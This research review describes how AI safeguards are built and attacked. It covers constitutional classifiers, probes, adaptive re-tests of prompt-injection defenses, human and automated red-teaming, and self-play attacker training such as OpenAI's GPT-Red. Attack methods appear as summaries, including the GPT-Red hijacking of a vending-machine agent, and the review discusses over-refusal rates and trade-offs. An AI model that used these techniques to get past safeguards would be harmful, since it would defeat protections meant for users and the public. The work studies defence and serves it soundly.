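In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe a process with five steps:

1. People write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what is forbidden and what is allowed. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include explaining high-school chemistry.
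2. A model without refusal training writes requests covering every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. A program varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, often in combination.
4. A model receives descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, some of them very long or spread over several turns.
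5. The researchers train the classifiers on all of this, together with harmless requests from contractors.

Nobody has to label the generated examples by hand, because a model wrote each one for a known category. The allowed categories are there to limit over-refusal. Without them, a classifier could easily learn to block chemistry in general.

The input classifier screens the request. After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears.

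### Tests of the first version

Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 of them made a serious attempt. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that drew detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as an unrestricted model's answer on a list of key facts. The testers spent about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and none of their 113 reports passed on all ten questions. Many of the highest-scoring reports relied more on weaknesses in the grading than in the classifiers. For example, some testers obtained very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected facts.

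The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so its results were poor evidence about any filter a company could use. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, with many more allowed categories, new thresholds and a smaller underlying model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the same research, reports a test on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In the sample of 5,000 conversations used to measure refusals, that increase was about 19 extra refusals and wasn't statistically significant. It was larger for questions about chemistry.

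Sharma and colleagues report almost the same success rates on 5,681 prompts that used techniques missing from the variations in the training data. This suggests the classifiers can recognize some unfamiliar techniques. But the test was static. The team had also set the classifiers' thresholds to block as many of its own jailbreak prompts as possible within limits on false alarms, which may have made the results look a little better.

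An adaptive test followed in February 2025, when Anthropic challenged the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used an attack that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

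According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the four winners needed an average of 50 hours each, and none needed fewer than 33. That average leaves out everyone who failed, and dividing all 3,700 hours by the four successes gives 925 hours per success, which is closer to what an attacker should expect at the outset. The winning answers were also incomplete. Averaged over the eight questions, they scored about 69% as high as an unrestricted model's answers, although participants had little reason to improve an answer once it had passed.

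The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, and on one question they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback. Someone who wanted a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas a company could normally update them and investigate users who kept triggering them.

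### The 2026 version

Later testing exposed a weakness in using two separate classifiers. The output classifier had no access to the request, so it could miss answers that look harmless alone but are harmful as a reply to a particular request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced both with a single "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the request as the model writes the answer. This used 50% more compute than the older system, so they looked for ways to reduce it.

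The first change was to split the screening into two stages. A lightweight classifier checked everything and passed about 10% of the traffic to a larger one. If the lightweight classifier uses a third as much compute, the total is 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43% of the compute needed to run the larger one on everything. The first stage can also raise many false alarms without annoying users, because a flag leads only to a second check. With newer underlying models and other engineering improvements, total compute fell by a factor of 5.4.

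They then replaced the first stage with a probe, a tiny classifier that reuses the activations the protected model computes anyway. After token t, its score is

z_t = w · (activations at t) + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and a high score means that the exchange looks harmful. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion.

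The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to produce a score after every token. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin identically, and ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% estimate throughout their shared opening. The researchers therefore averaged scores over 16 tokens and weighted the error at each position by

exp(z_t) / (sum of exp(z) over all positions).

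Suppose the averaged scores at three positions in a harmful exchange are −3, −2 and 4. The last position gets 99.7% of the weight, so rating the opening harmless adds almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalizes a single confident false alarm.

In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier, and the verdict combines both scores. Combining them works better than using either alone because the probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the total falls from about 43% to about 5.5% of the compute needed to run the classifier on all traffic, which agrees with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report for this step.

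Human testers attacked each version using eight questions about weapons. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
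| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final system increases computing by roughly 1%. The system uses about 1/40 as much computing as the exchange classifier and about 1/29 as much as the older pair. During an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model.

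The gain in robustness is less certain than the savings. The final system had one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, that many attempts would turn up 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time, so the lower count could easily be luck. Pooling the three newer systems gives better evidence of a gain, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate. The testers of the last two systems also had advantages, including sample questions with grading criteria. However, experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

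### The over-refusal budget

Anthropic's reported 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares two different measures. The 0.38% is an estimated increase from a small sample, while the 0.05% is the share of all production traffic that the new system flagged. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073%, so on a like-for-like comparison refusals fell by about a third. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one.

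Even tiny refusal rates matter because harmless conversations vastly outnumber attacks. If a service has ten million conversations a day, and ten are serious attempts to get help with a weapon, a system that refuses 0.05% blocks 5,000 conversations. Even if it catches all ten attackers, 499 of every 500 blocked conversations are harmless. At the prototype's 44%, it would block 4.4 million. This leaves a defender much less freedom than an attacker, who can try a thousand bad ideas without disrupting other users.

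### Reacting to a new jailbreak

A defense that fails occasionally may still be adequate if the developer can repair it quickly. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested how much a classifier can learn from a single successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, including PAIR. A language model summarized the strategy behind each example, then wrote up to 1,000 imitations that made other forbidden requests. The researchers trained Llama Guard 2, an open classifier, on these imitations and ordinary conversations, and used it to screen requests for three models.

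The attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on new attacks using the same strategies and more than 15-fold on modified versions, such as the same attack with a different encoding. Much of this drop came from training on the imitations. Attacks of both kinds together succeeded 12% of the time when the classifier trained only on the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when it trained on the full set of imitations. Refusals of harmless requests barely rose.

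However, the modified attacks were chosen in advance, so nobody tried to beat the updated classifier. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer could recognize a successful jailbreak afterward. They warned that a quick repair helps little if a single harmful answer can cause serious damage.

Anthropic later tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from its human testers, divided by date. Training on imitations of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. In its deployment report, Anthropic said that building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one or two hours. Deploying it sometimes took days. The update also raised the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

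The machine work takes less than three hours, but Anthropic estimated that a typical fix would take one to ten days, and that a weakness requiring a new kind of defense would take weeks or months. The winners of the public challenge needed 50 hours on average, so only a fix that takes a day or two is about as quick. Anthropic also can't start on a fix until it notices the attack or someone reports the jailbreak. After a jailbreak led to US export controls on Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

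Automation is also starting to help detect attacks. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026), Zhang, Xia and colleagues have Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. At a 1% false-positive rate, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. But a 1% false-positive rate is 20 times the share of traffic that the 2026 classifiers refused. In the imaginary service above, it would produce about 100,000 false alarms a day. That is too many to block or for people to read, so Claude also gives each conversation a priority score for human review.

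### Weeks of work on biology

Anthropic released Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. The system passed blocked requests to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. Anthropic chose this approach because making the classifier more precise first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff repaired the classifier over several weeks. They consulted experts inside and outside the company and rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out harmless uses in detail. They then generated new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85%. Most of the newly allowed questions concern health and education, such as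 how to interpret a lab result. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to Opus 5, so professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for much of their work.

Anthropic doesn't break down the time by step, but if retraining took about as long as it had in 2025, nearly all of those weeks went into deciding where to draw the boundary and checking the result. Language models could help draft such rules, but someone has to decide how much legitimate vaccine research to obstruct to make a biological weapon harder to build, because no training set contains the answer. The same problem can arise whenever a developer responds to a new danger. In June 2026, after complaints about a different set of Fable 5 safeguards, which restricted help with AI development, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

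### Where people still do the work

Machines largely carry out this defense, writing nearly all the training examples and screening all the traffic, but people invented it. They thought of scoring the request and answer together after testing showed why separate classifiers failed. The attack-writing model in the original pipeline works from descriptions of known techniques, which limits how well it can prepare a classifier for a new one.

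Testing still takes a lot of human labor. People spent roughly 10,000 hours attacking the classifiers across the prototype test, the public challenge and the test of the final 2026 system, partly because an automated search may miss the best attack. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a team relying only on generated tests can overfit its classifier to them, and they consider regular human red-teaming essential. Anthropic also found that government testers discovered more sophisticated weaknesses when it gave them prototypes and deeper access to its systems.

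Human testers can also find faults outside the classifier. During the prototype test, one report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but a bug let testers read up to 128 more tokens before the system stopped the output.

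## Re-tests of published defenses with adaptive attacks

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) re-tested R2D2, the model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG. Its first attack, a human-written template combined with random search, jailbroke several Llama models on all 50 test requests but R2D2 on only 12%. R2D2 had been trained to refuse requests followed by a suffix, so the researchers wrote a template with a different layout. The new template worked on 90% of requests without random search and on all of them with it. It was less effective on models such as Llama 2, so it seems to have exploited a weakness particular to R2D2.

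The attacks in a static test are usually older than the defense, so its developer has often seen them and may have trained on them. A defense can keep the attack success rate close to 0% by detecting a feature the attacks share, then fail as soon as an attacker changes that feature. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, for example, the standard static attack is a single template.

An adaptive re-test is informative mainly when the attack works, since a failed attack may only mean that the attacker didn't try hard enough.

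### Twelve defenses

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The defenses were of four types:

- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective text found by optimization.
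- Three train the model: circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.
- Four are filters: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Two rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the suspicious text. MELON runs an agent a second time on a dummy task, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions.

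The team used four kinds of attack, which all propose candidates, score them, keep the best and try again. They used GCG, a gradient search over text, only against RPO because they consider such searches unreliable. In the reinforcement learning attack, they gave the methods section of the defense's paper to an attacker model without safety training, and ran 32 sessions of five tries on each example. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new candidates at a time, a second model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the search stopped after 800 queries. The fourth attack was a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The team picked the attacks they thought most likely to work on each defense, so no defense faced all four.

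The table shows prompt injection on AgentDojo. The agent is Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, where it is Meta-SecAlign's own 70-billion-parameter model. The median number of queries covers only the scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Defense | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries to succeed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
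| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

PIGuard did best, but the agent completed only about half as many user tasks with it. Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor barely helped even against the static attack.

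The static attack also never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense. A developer who used it to test a new defense on that model could have reported a perfect score even if the defense did nothing. The search attack succeeded against GPT-5 Mini 75% of the time without a defense, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Both defenses helped, although Nasr and colleagues expect a larger attack budget to overcome them.

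The team used reinforcement learning against the other four defenses. It succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO (GCG reached 96%), on 100% against circuit breakers and in every case against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker made the model do a different task from the one assigned, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. The results for RPO and Data Sentinel are a problem for automated defense because their developers had optimized both against attacks. Data Sentinel used a min-max objective, like the one Mądry and colleagues wrote for images. Both defenses most likely failed because the attacks used in training were much weaker than the later ones.

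Keeping MELON's details secret helped only a little. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defense and 95% of the time with a full description of it.

Other re-tests also found that adaptive attacks weaken published defenses, but the size of the effect varies. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study in which adaptive attacks beat all eight prompt-injection defenses tested, each more than half the time. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the strongest static attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded 21.7% of the time, averaged over several defenses, and the strongest adaptive attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time. PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign were among the best defenses on the static test, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them up to 50% of the time.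 Even 50% is well below the rates in the table, so a re-test's success rate also depends on the attacker and the underlying model.

### Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training

Two of the training defenses described earlier had already failed re-tests. In the original evaluation of circuit breakers, an attack that directly adjusts the model's input vectors succeeded 15.7% of the time on Mistral 7B and 9.6% on Llama 3 8B. Schwinn and Simon Geisler changed the attack's optimizer and its starting text, which raised the rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. They then checked 20 answers per request during the attack instead of one, and reached 100% on both models.

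The last step counts the best of many answers. This method inflates other success rates, but it is fair here because someone with the weights can generate as many answers as they like. The bigger limitation is that the attack edits the model's input vectors, which customers of a closed model can't do. The same attack reached 100% on ordinary models such as Llama 2, so it doesn't show that circuit breakers are unusually weak. The 100% success rate in *The Attacker Moves Second* is stronger evidence against circuit breakers because that attack used only text.

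*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) tested latent adversarial training against an attack that removes a model's tendency to refuse by deleting one direction from its internal activations. The trained model resisted somewhat better when the direction came from another model. But when the direction came from its own activations, the attack worked better than on models with simpler training, a weakness that testing only with other models' directions would have missed. The training seems to have concentrated refusal in fewer directions, which makes it easier to delete.

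### People against automated attackers

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced red-teamers to attack hardened versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat window. Up to three testers could try each request, with up to 30 minutes each. In the table's automated column, a request counts as broken if any of six attacks, including GCG and PAIR, worked. DERTA trains a model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer.

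| Defense | Six automated attacks | Human testers | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |

The first two defenses look about equally strong against the automated attacks, but people broke one far more often than the other. The automated attacks had only a single message per attempt, while more than 90% of the successful human jailbreaks took several turns. The gap between human and automated results therefore reflects both human skill and a weakness to long conversations, which a program could also exploit. Li and colleagues also note that the human testing cost orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost might come out differently.

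By late 2025, the gap was smaller. Nasr and colleagues compared their search attack with the competition's participants on 29 scenarios both had attempted. For each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. But the participants had a large advantage because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. If repeated runs were independent and all the scenarios were equally hard, a second run would have raised 69% to about 90%. Some scenarios are surely harder than others, so the real gain would be smaller.

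Individual results are a better guide. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. At least on these tasks, automated attack had therefore roughly caught up with a committed individual but not with a crowd.

The researchers mostly automated the execution of the attacks. They still had to choose a method for each defense and write a scoring rule for the reinforcement-learning attacks. On StruQ, the attacker learned to get a high score by repeating a string many times, which was not evidence about the defense, so the researchers checked successes by hand. The search covered many encodings, languages and disguises, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy.

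### Rankings under common conditions

Re-tests rarely show which defense is best, because each re-test uses its own models and attacks. Xu and colleagues ran five defenses against the same 13 attacks on two models. They measured the share of successful attacks that a defense prevents, or (α − α_d) / α, where α is the attack success rate without the defense and α_d is the rate with it. The table shows their results averaged over the 13 attacks.

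| Defense | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Guard, a classifier that reads the model's activations | 88% | 92% | 3.2 seconds |
| Circuit breakers | 71% | 77% | 0.2 seconds |
| Llama Guard, a separate safeguard classifier | 69% | 58% | 0.8 seconds |
| Aligner, a second model that rewrites answers | 45% | 39% | 29.7 seconds |
| SelfReminder, a safety reminder in the prompt | 31% | 91% | 1.4 seconds |

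A simple reminder nearly matches the best defense on Llama but comes last on Mistral, so even when defenses are tested under the same conditions, their ranking on one model may not hold on another. Hidden State Guard did worse than its average against ActorBreaker, an attack that spreads a request over several turns, preventing only 32% of otherwise successful attacks on Mistral and 46% on Llama.

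The attacks were run with their original settings. One of them was the template and random search from the start of this section, and circuit breakers prevented about 90% of its successes. Rewriting the template had made this attack succeed against R2D2, but nobody rewrote it for circuit breakers. Hidden State Guard's first place is uncertain for the same reason. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes attacks that search for a harmful answer and harmless-looking activations at the same time, and that consistently got past the best defenses that work on activations. Xu and colleagues themselves want such defenses tested with adaptive attacks.

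### Which defenses get re-tested

A defense is much easier to re-test when its code and weights are public. Schwinn and Geisler thanked the developers of circuit breakers for releasing both, which saved them a lot of work. Re-tests therefore mostly cover academic methods on open models, and many of these take few resources to build. Three of the four filters in *The Attacker Moves Second* are small classifiers that their developers fine-tuned on known attacks. A failed attempt to break a defense is also probably harder to publish than a successful one.

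The 12 defenses do not include "plan-then-execute" systems such as CaMeL, which might have withstood the attacks. In these systems, an agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues skipped them because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such systems suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

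Defenses outside the model have also held in some adaptive tests. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets under nine defense configurations. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in program code checked each answer before the user saw it, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. But a program can easily check for a secret it already knows, and no comparable check exists for instructions that would help build a weapon. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a system that restricts an agent's actions from outside the model. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before being adapted to the defense and 2.6% afterward, though this was a small preliminary test (n = 3).

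A successful re-test shows that one version of one defense fails against an attacker with a certain amount of access and effort. The defense's original score is no longer evidence of how it performs in the worst case. Twelve failures out of 12 are strong evidence against trusting static tests, but they don't establish the failure rate of defenses in general, because the 12 weren't a random sample.

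Re-tests are also weak evidence of how well a defense slows down an attacker who can't retry freely. Nasr and colleagues wanted to learn whether defenses could be broken, not how much effort it would take, and they didn't ban attackers. In the competition, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one Gemini 2.5 Pro agent without MELON, and 0.4% with it. These figures are rough, since submissions often succeeded at a higher rate with PromptGuard than without it. Suppose a company caught 10% of failed attempts and banned the account each time. An attacker who needed 13 tries, the median for the undefended agent in the first table, would avoid a ban about 28% of the time, compared with less than 1% for one who needed 46, the median with PIGuard.

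## Attackers and defenders trained against each other

An attacker who re-tests a finished defense has the advantage of moving second. Developers can reduce some of that advantage by letting an attacker adapt while they train the model, which exposes the model to new attacks before release. Academic groups have tried this on open models since 2023. By 2026, OpenAI was using about as much compute to train one such attacker as it used for a main product's reinforcement learning.

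### From alternating rounds to self-play

In the basic game, an attacker model writes a prompt, a defender model answers it, and a judge gives a reward that is high when the answer is safe and useful. As in Mądry and colleagues' formulation for images, the goal of training is to find the defender that does best against the strongest attacker. But a model now searches for the attacks, and it can apply what it learns from one attack to the next.

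MART (multi-round automatic red-teaming), which Ge and colleagues published in 2023, trains an attacker model and a defender model in rounds. In each round, the attacker writes prompts and reward models score the defender's answers. The attacker then trains on the prompts that drew unsafe answers, and the defender trains on its own answers that scored as safe and helpful. Four rounds cut the rate of unsafe answers on adversarial tests by up to 84.7%. SEAS, which Diao and colleagues published in 2024, also trains both models in rounds. After three rounds, its defender was about as safe as GPT-4 on the paper's tests, and its attacker had become better at attacking other advanced models.

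In both methods, each model trains against an opponent that doesn't change until the next round. An attacker can waste much of a round perfecting a trick that the defender is about to learn to resist. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, which removes this delay by having a single model play both roles and learn from both as it goes. The attacker rewrites plain requests, trying to disguise harmful ones and make harmless ones look dangerous. Both players reason in private before they answer.

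The defender earns points for giving a harmless answer and for refusing only when the prompt is harmful. The attacker's score is the defender's with the sign reversed. If each part adds or subtracts one point, the defender earns 2 for refusing a harmful request and loses 2 for giving a harmful answer. It earns 2 for answering a harmless request but 0 for refusing one, so the attacker also gains by provoking needless refusals.

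Liu and colleagues prove that a defender in this kind of game is safe against every prompt if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its own strategy. They assume that a plain refusal gives the defender a reward of exactly 0. At equilibrium, the defender's average reward must be at least 0, because otherwise it would do better to refuse everything. No prompt can push that average lower, or the attacker would already be sending it. Every prompt therefore gives the defender an average reward of at least 0, which Liu and colleagues count as safe.

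The guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds, because "safe" means only that the judge rates a response as safe, and a model that refused everything would also qualify. Nobody can confirm that training has reached an equilibrium, since an attacker may stop improving even though better attacks exist.

The experiments give more direct support. An attacker trained against a fixed defender drifted toward a few patterns, and the self-play attacker's prompts were 21.8% more diverse than its prompts, as measured by differences in meaning. The self-play defender was 65.5% more robust on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, than a defender trained on fixed attacks. These are relative gains, so they don't show how often attacks still succeeded. Private reasoning also made the attacks more diverse and reduced refusals of harmless requests.

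### An attacker that starts without templates

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, went back to alternating rounds but gave the attacker no examples of jailbreaks. Its instructions say only to rewrite a request and keep its meaning. The attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model, earns

(bypass score) × (intent score).

The bypass score is the answer's StrongREJECT score. The intent score measures how well the answer meets the original request. Multiplying the two stops the attacker from scoring well by rewriting a dangerous request into a harmless one that the defender answers.

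Training the defender, Llama 3.1 8B, was harder. The training method compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones, but at first the defender complied with nearly every disguised request, so there were few refusals to reinforce. This training raised its refusal rate on the attacker's successful prompts from 0% to only 48%. The researchers then sampled many answers to each prompt, kept the best refusals and trained the model on those, along with ordinary helpful answers.

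They tested the defender on five kinds of attack that neither model had seen in training. As a control, they trained the same base model the same way, but with attacks from PAIR. The table gives StrongREJECT scores averaged over two sets of requests. Lower scores are better for the defender. AutoDAN mutates prompts, and PAP uses human-written persuasion techniques.

| Attack | No added training | Trained on PAIR attacks | CHASE, round 1 | CHASE, round 3 |
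|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

CHASE lowered scores by an average of 43.2% after one round and 76.0% after three. The control is more informative because it changes only the source of the attacks. With PAIR excluded from the average, training on PAIR's attacks lowered the score by about 9%, while one round of CHASE lowered it by about 51%. Training against an attacker that had to find its own methods therefore generalized much better.

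The defender became less useful, however. It refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it answered only 44.4% of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, and only 8% of those set in games or fiction. Its score on MT-Bench, the ten-point conversation test, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that refusing fictional framings is a reasonable trade-off, since so many jailbreaks use them. But part of the protection seems to come from refusing a whole style of request. After the first round, a set of hand-written jailbreaks still succeeded 27.8% of the time.

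Over the three rounds, the share of the attacker's prompts that counted as successful rose from 51% to 76%, but the answers they drew got worse, with the average StrongREJECT score falling from 0.47 to 0.22.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI had been building toward large-scale self-play for some time. After the trained attackers of 2024, it developed one to look for prompt injections against its browser agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). It also trained each production model from GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 onward on attacks from a series of increasingly strong attackers (its two accounts differ on which model was the first trained this way).

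GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, started as a copy of GPT-5.5. According to the technical paper *GPT-Red*, a round of its training goes as follows:

1. The program picks a task, such as researching a question on the web, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data.
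3. GPT-Red drafts attacks in files and tries them on the defender. It can write code to test many versions, and it often sees the defender's token probabilities as well as its actions.
4. GPT-Red submits one final attack, and automated checks reject any that break the rules of the scenario.
5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes the task.
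6. The program updates both models.

Most of the tasks come from OpenAI's ordinary training, with a place added to each where the attacker can write. When the company trains its models on new kinds of work, it can turn those tasks into attack scenarios too. Since the defender has to finish the task, it can't win by refusing to open emails.

Smaller experiments support the design. OpenAI trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model that only received instructions, a fixed model that could also test its attacks on the defender, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. Training against the third attacker improved the defender fastest and made it the most robust. Later versions of this attacker were better against nearly all versions of the defender, old and new, so it kept its earlier skills as it learned new ones. An attacker that trained alone against a fixed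 defender did well against that defender and worse against others.

Attackers trained by self-play against one defender often still used a narrow range of methods. To widen that range, OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses. When it trained an early attacker against nine defenders at once, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's own weak points. Training against many defenders has a similar effect to the novelty bonus of Hong and colleagues, but the variety comes from the opponents instead of an extra term in the reward.

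The whole run used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI calls it the largest documented safety training run.

### GPT-Red as an attacker

By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly all of the models it faced, including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then tested it on scenarios from a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in which people tried to hijack AI agents with hidden instructions. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers on 13%, according to OpenAI's web post *GPT-Red*.

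Training accounts for only part of that gap. GPT-5.5 without the special training did about as well as the people when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better once it could query GPT-5.1. GPT-Red did better still. OpenAI reports no comparison of people and GPT-Red at equal time or cost, and it cautions that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. GPT-5.1 was also an easy target by then, scoring 0.423 out of 1 on OpenAI's test of known injections in search results and other tool outputs. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the next generation, scored 0.910.

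In a better test of the training, OpenAI gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 without that training the same tools and setup, and asked them to steal data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios, three times each. The two made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red continued to make progress.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real business, a vending machine in its office run by an AI agent from the company Andon Labs. GPT-Red practiced on a simulation and then attacked the live agent. It got an expensive item repriced at $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and canceled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were still being tested when it published the results.

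### The hardening of GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against it 0.05% of the time. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attacks called "fake chain-of-thought", which succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but about 4% against GPT-5.6. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals.

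The 0.05% figure is for what OpenAI calls "direct" injections. These involve no hidden text; a user openly tries to make the model break a rule set by the developer, such as never revealing a PIN. The attacks that hijack agents are "indirect" injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives GPT-Red's success rate with them as 3.77% on Sol, about 75 times the rate for direct injections.

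Both figures are averages over all attempts, and an average can fall much faster than the number of scenarios an attacker can break. For example, Anthropic reports that in a coding test of its own models with an automated attacker from the company Gray Swan, the success rate per attempt fell from 7.03% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.56% on Claude Opus 5. But the number of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts worked fell only from 23 to 13 out of 40.

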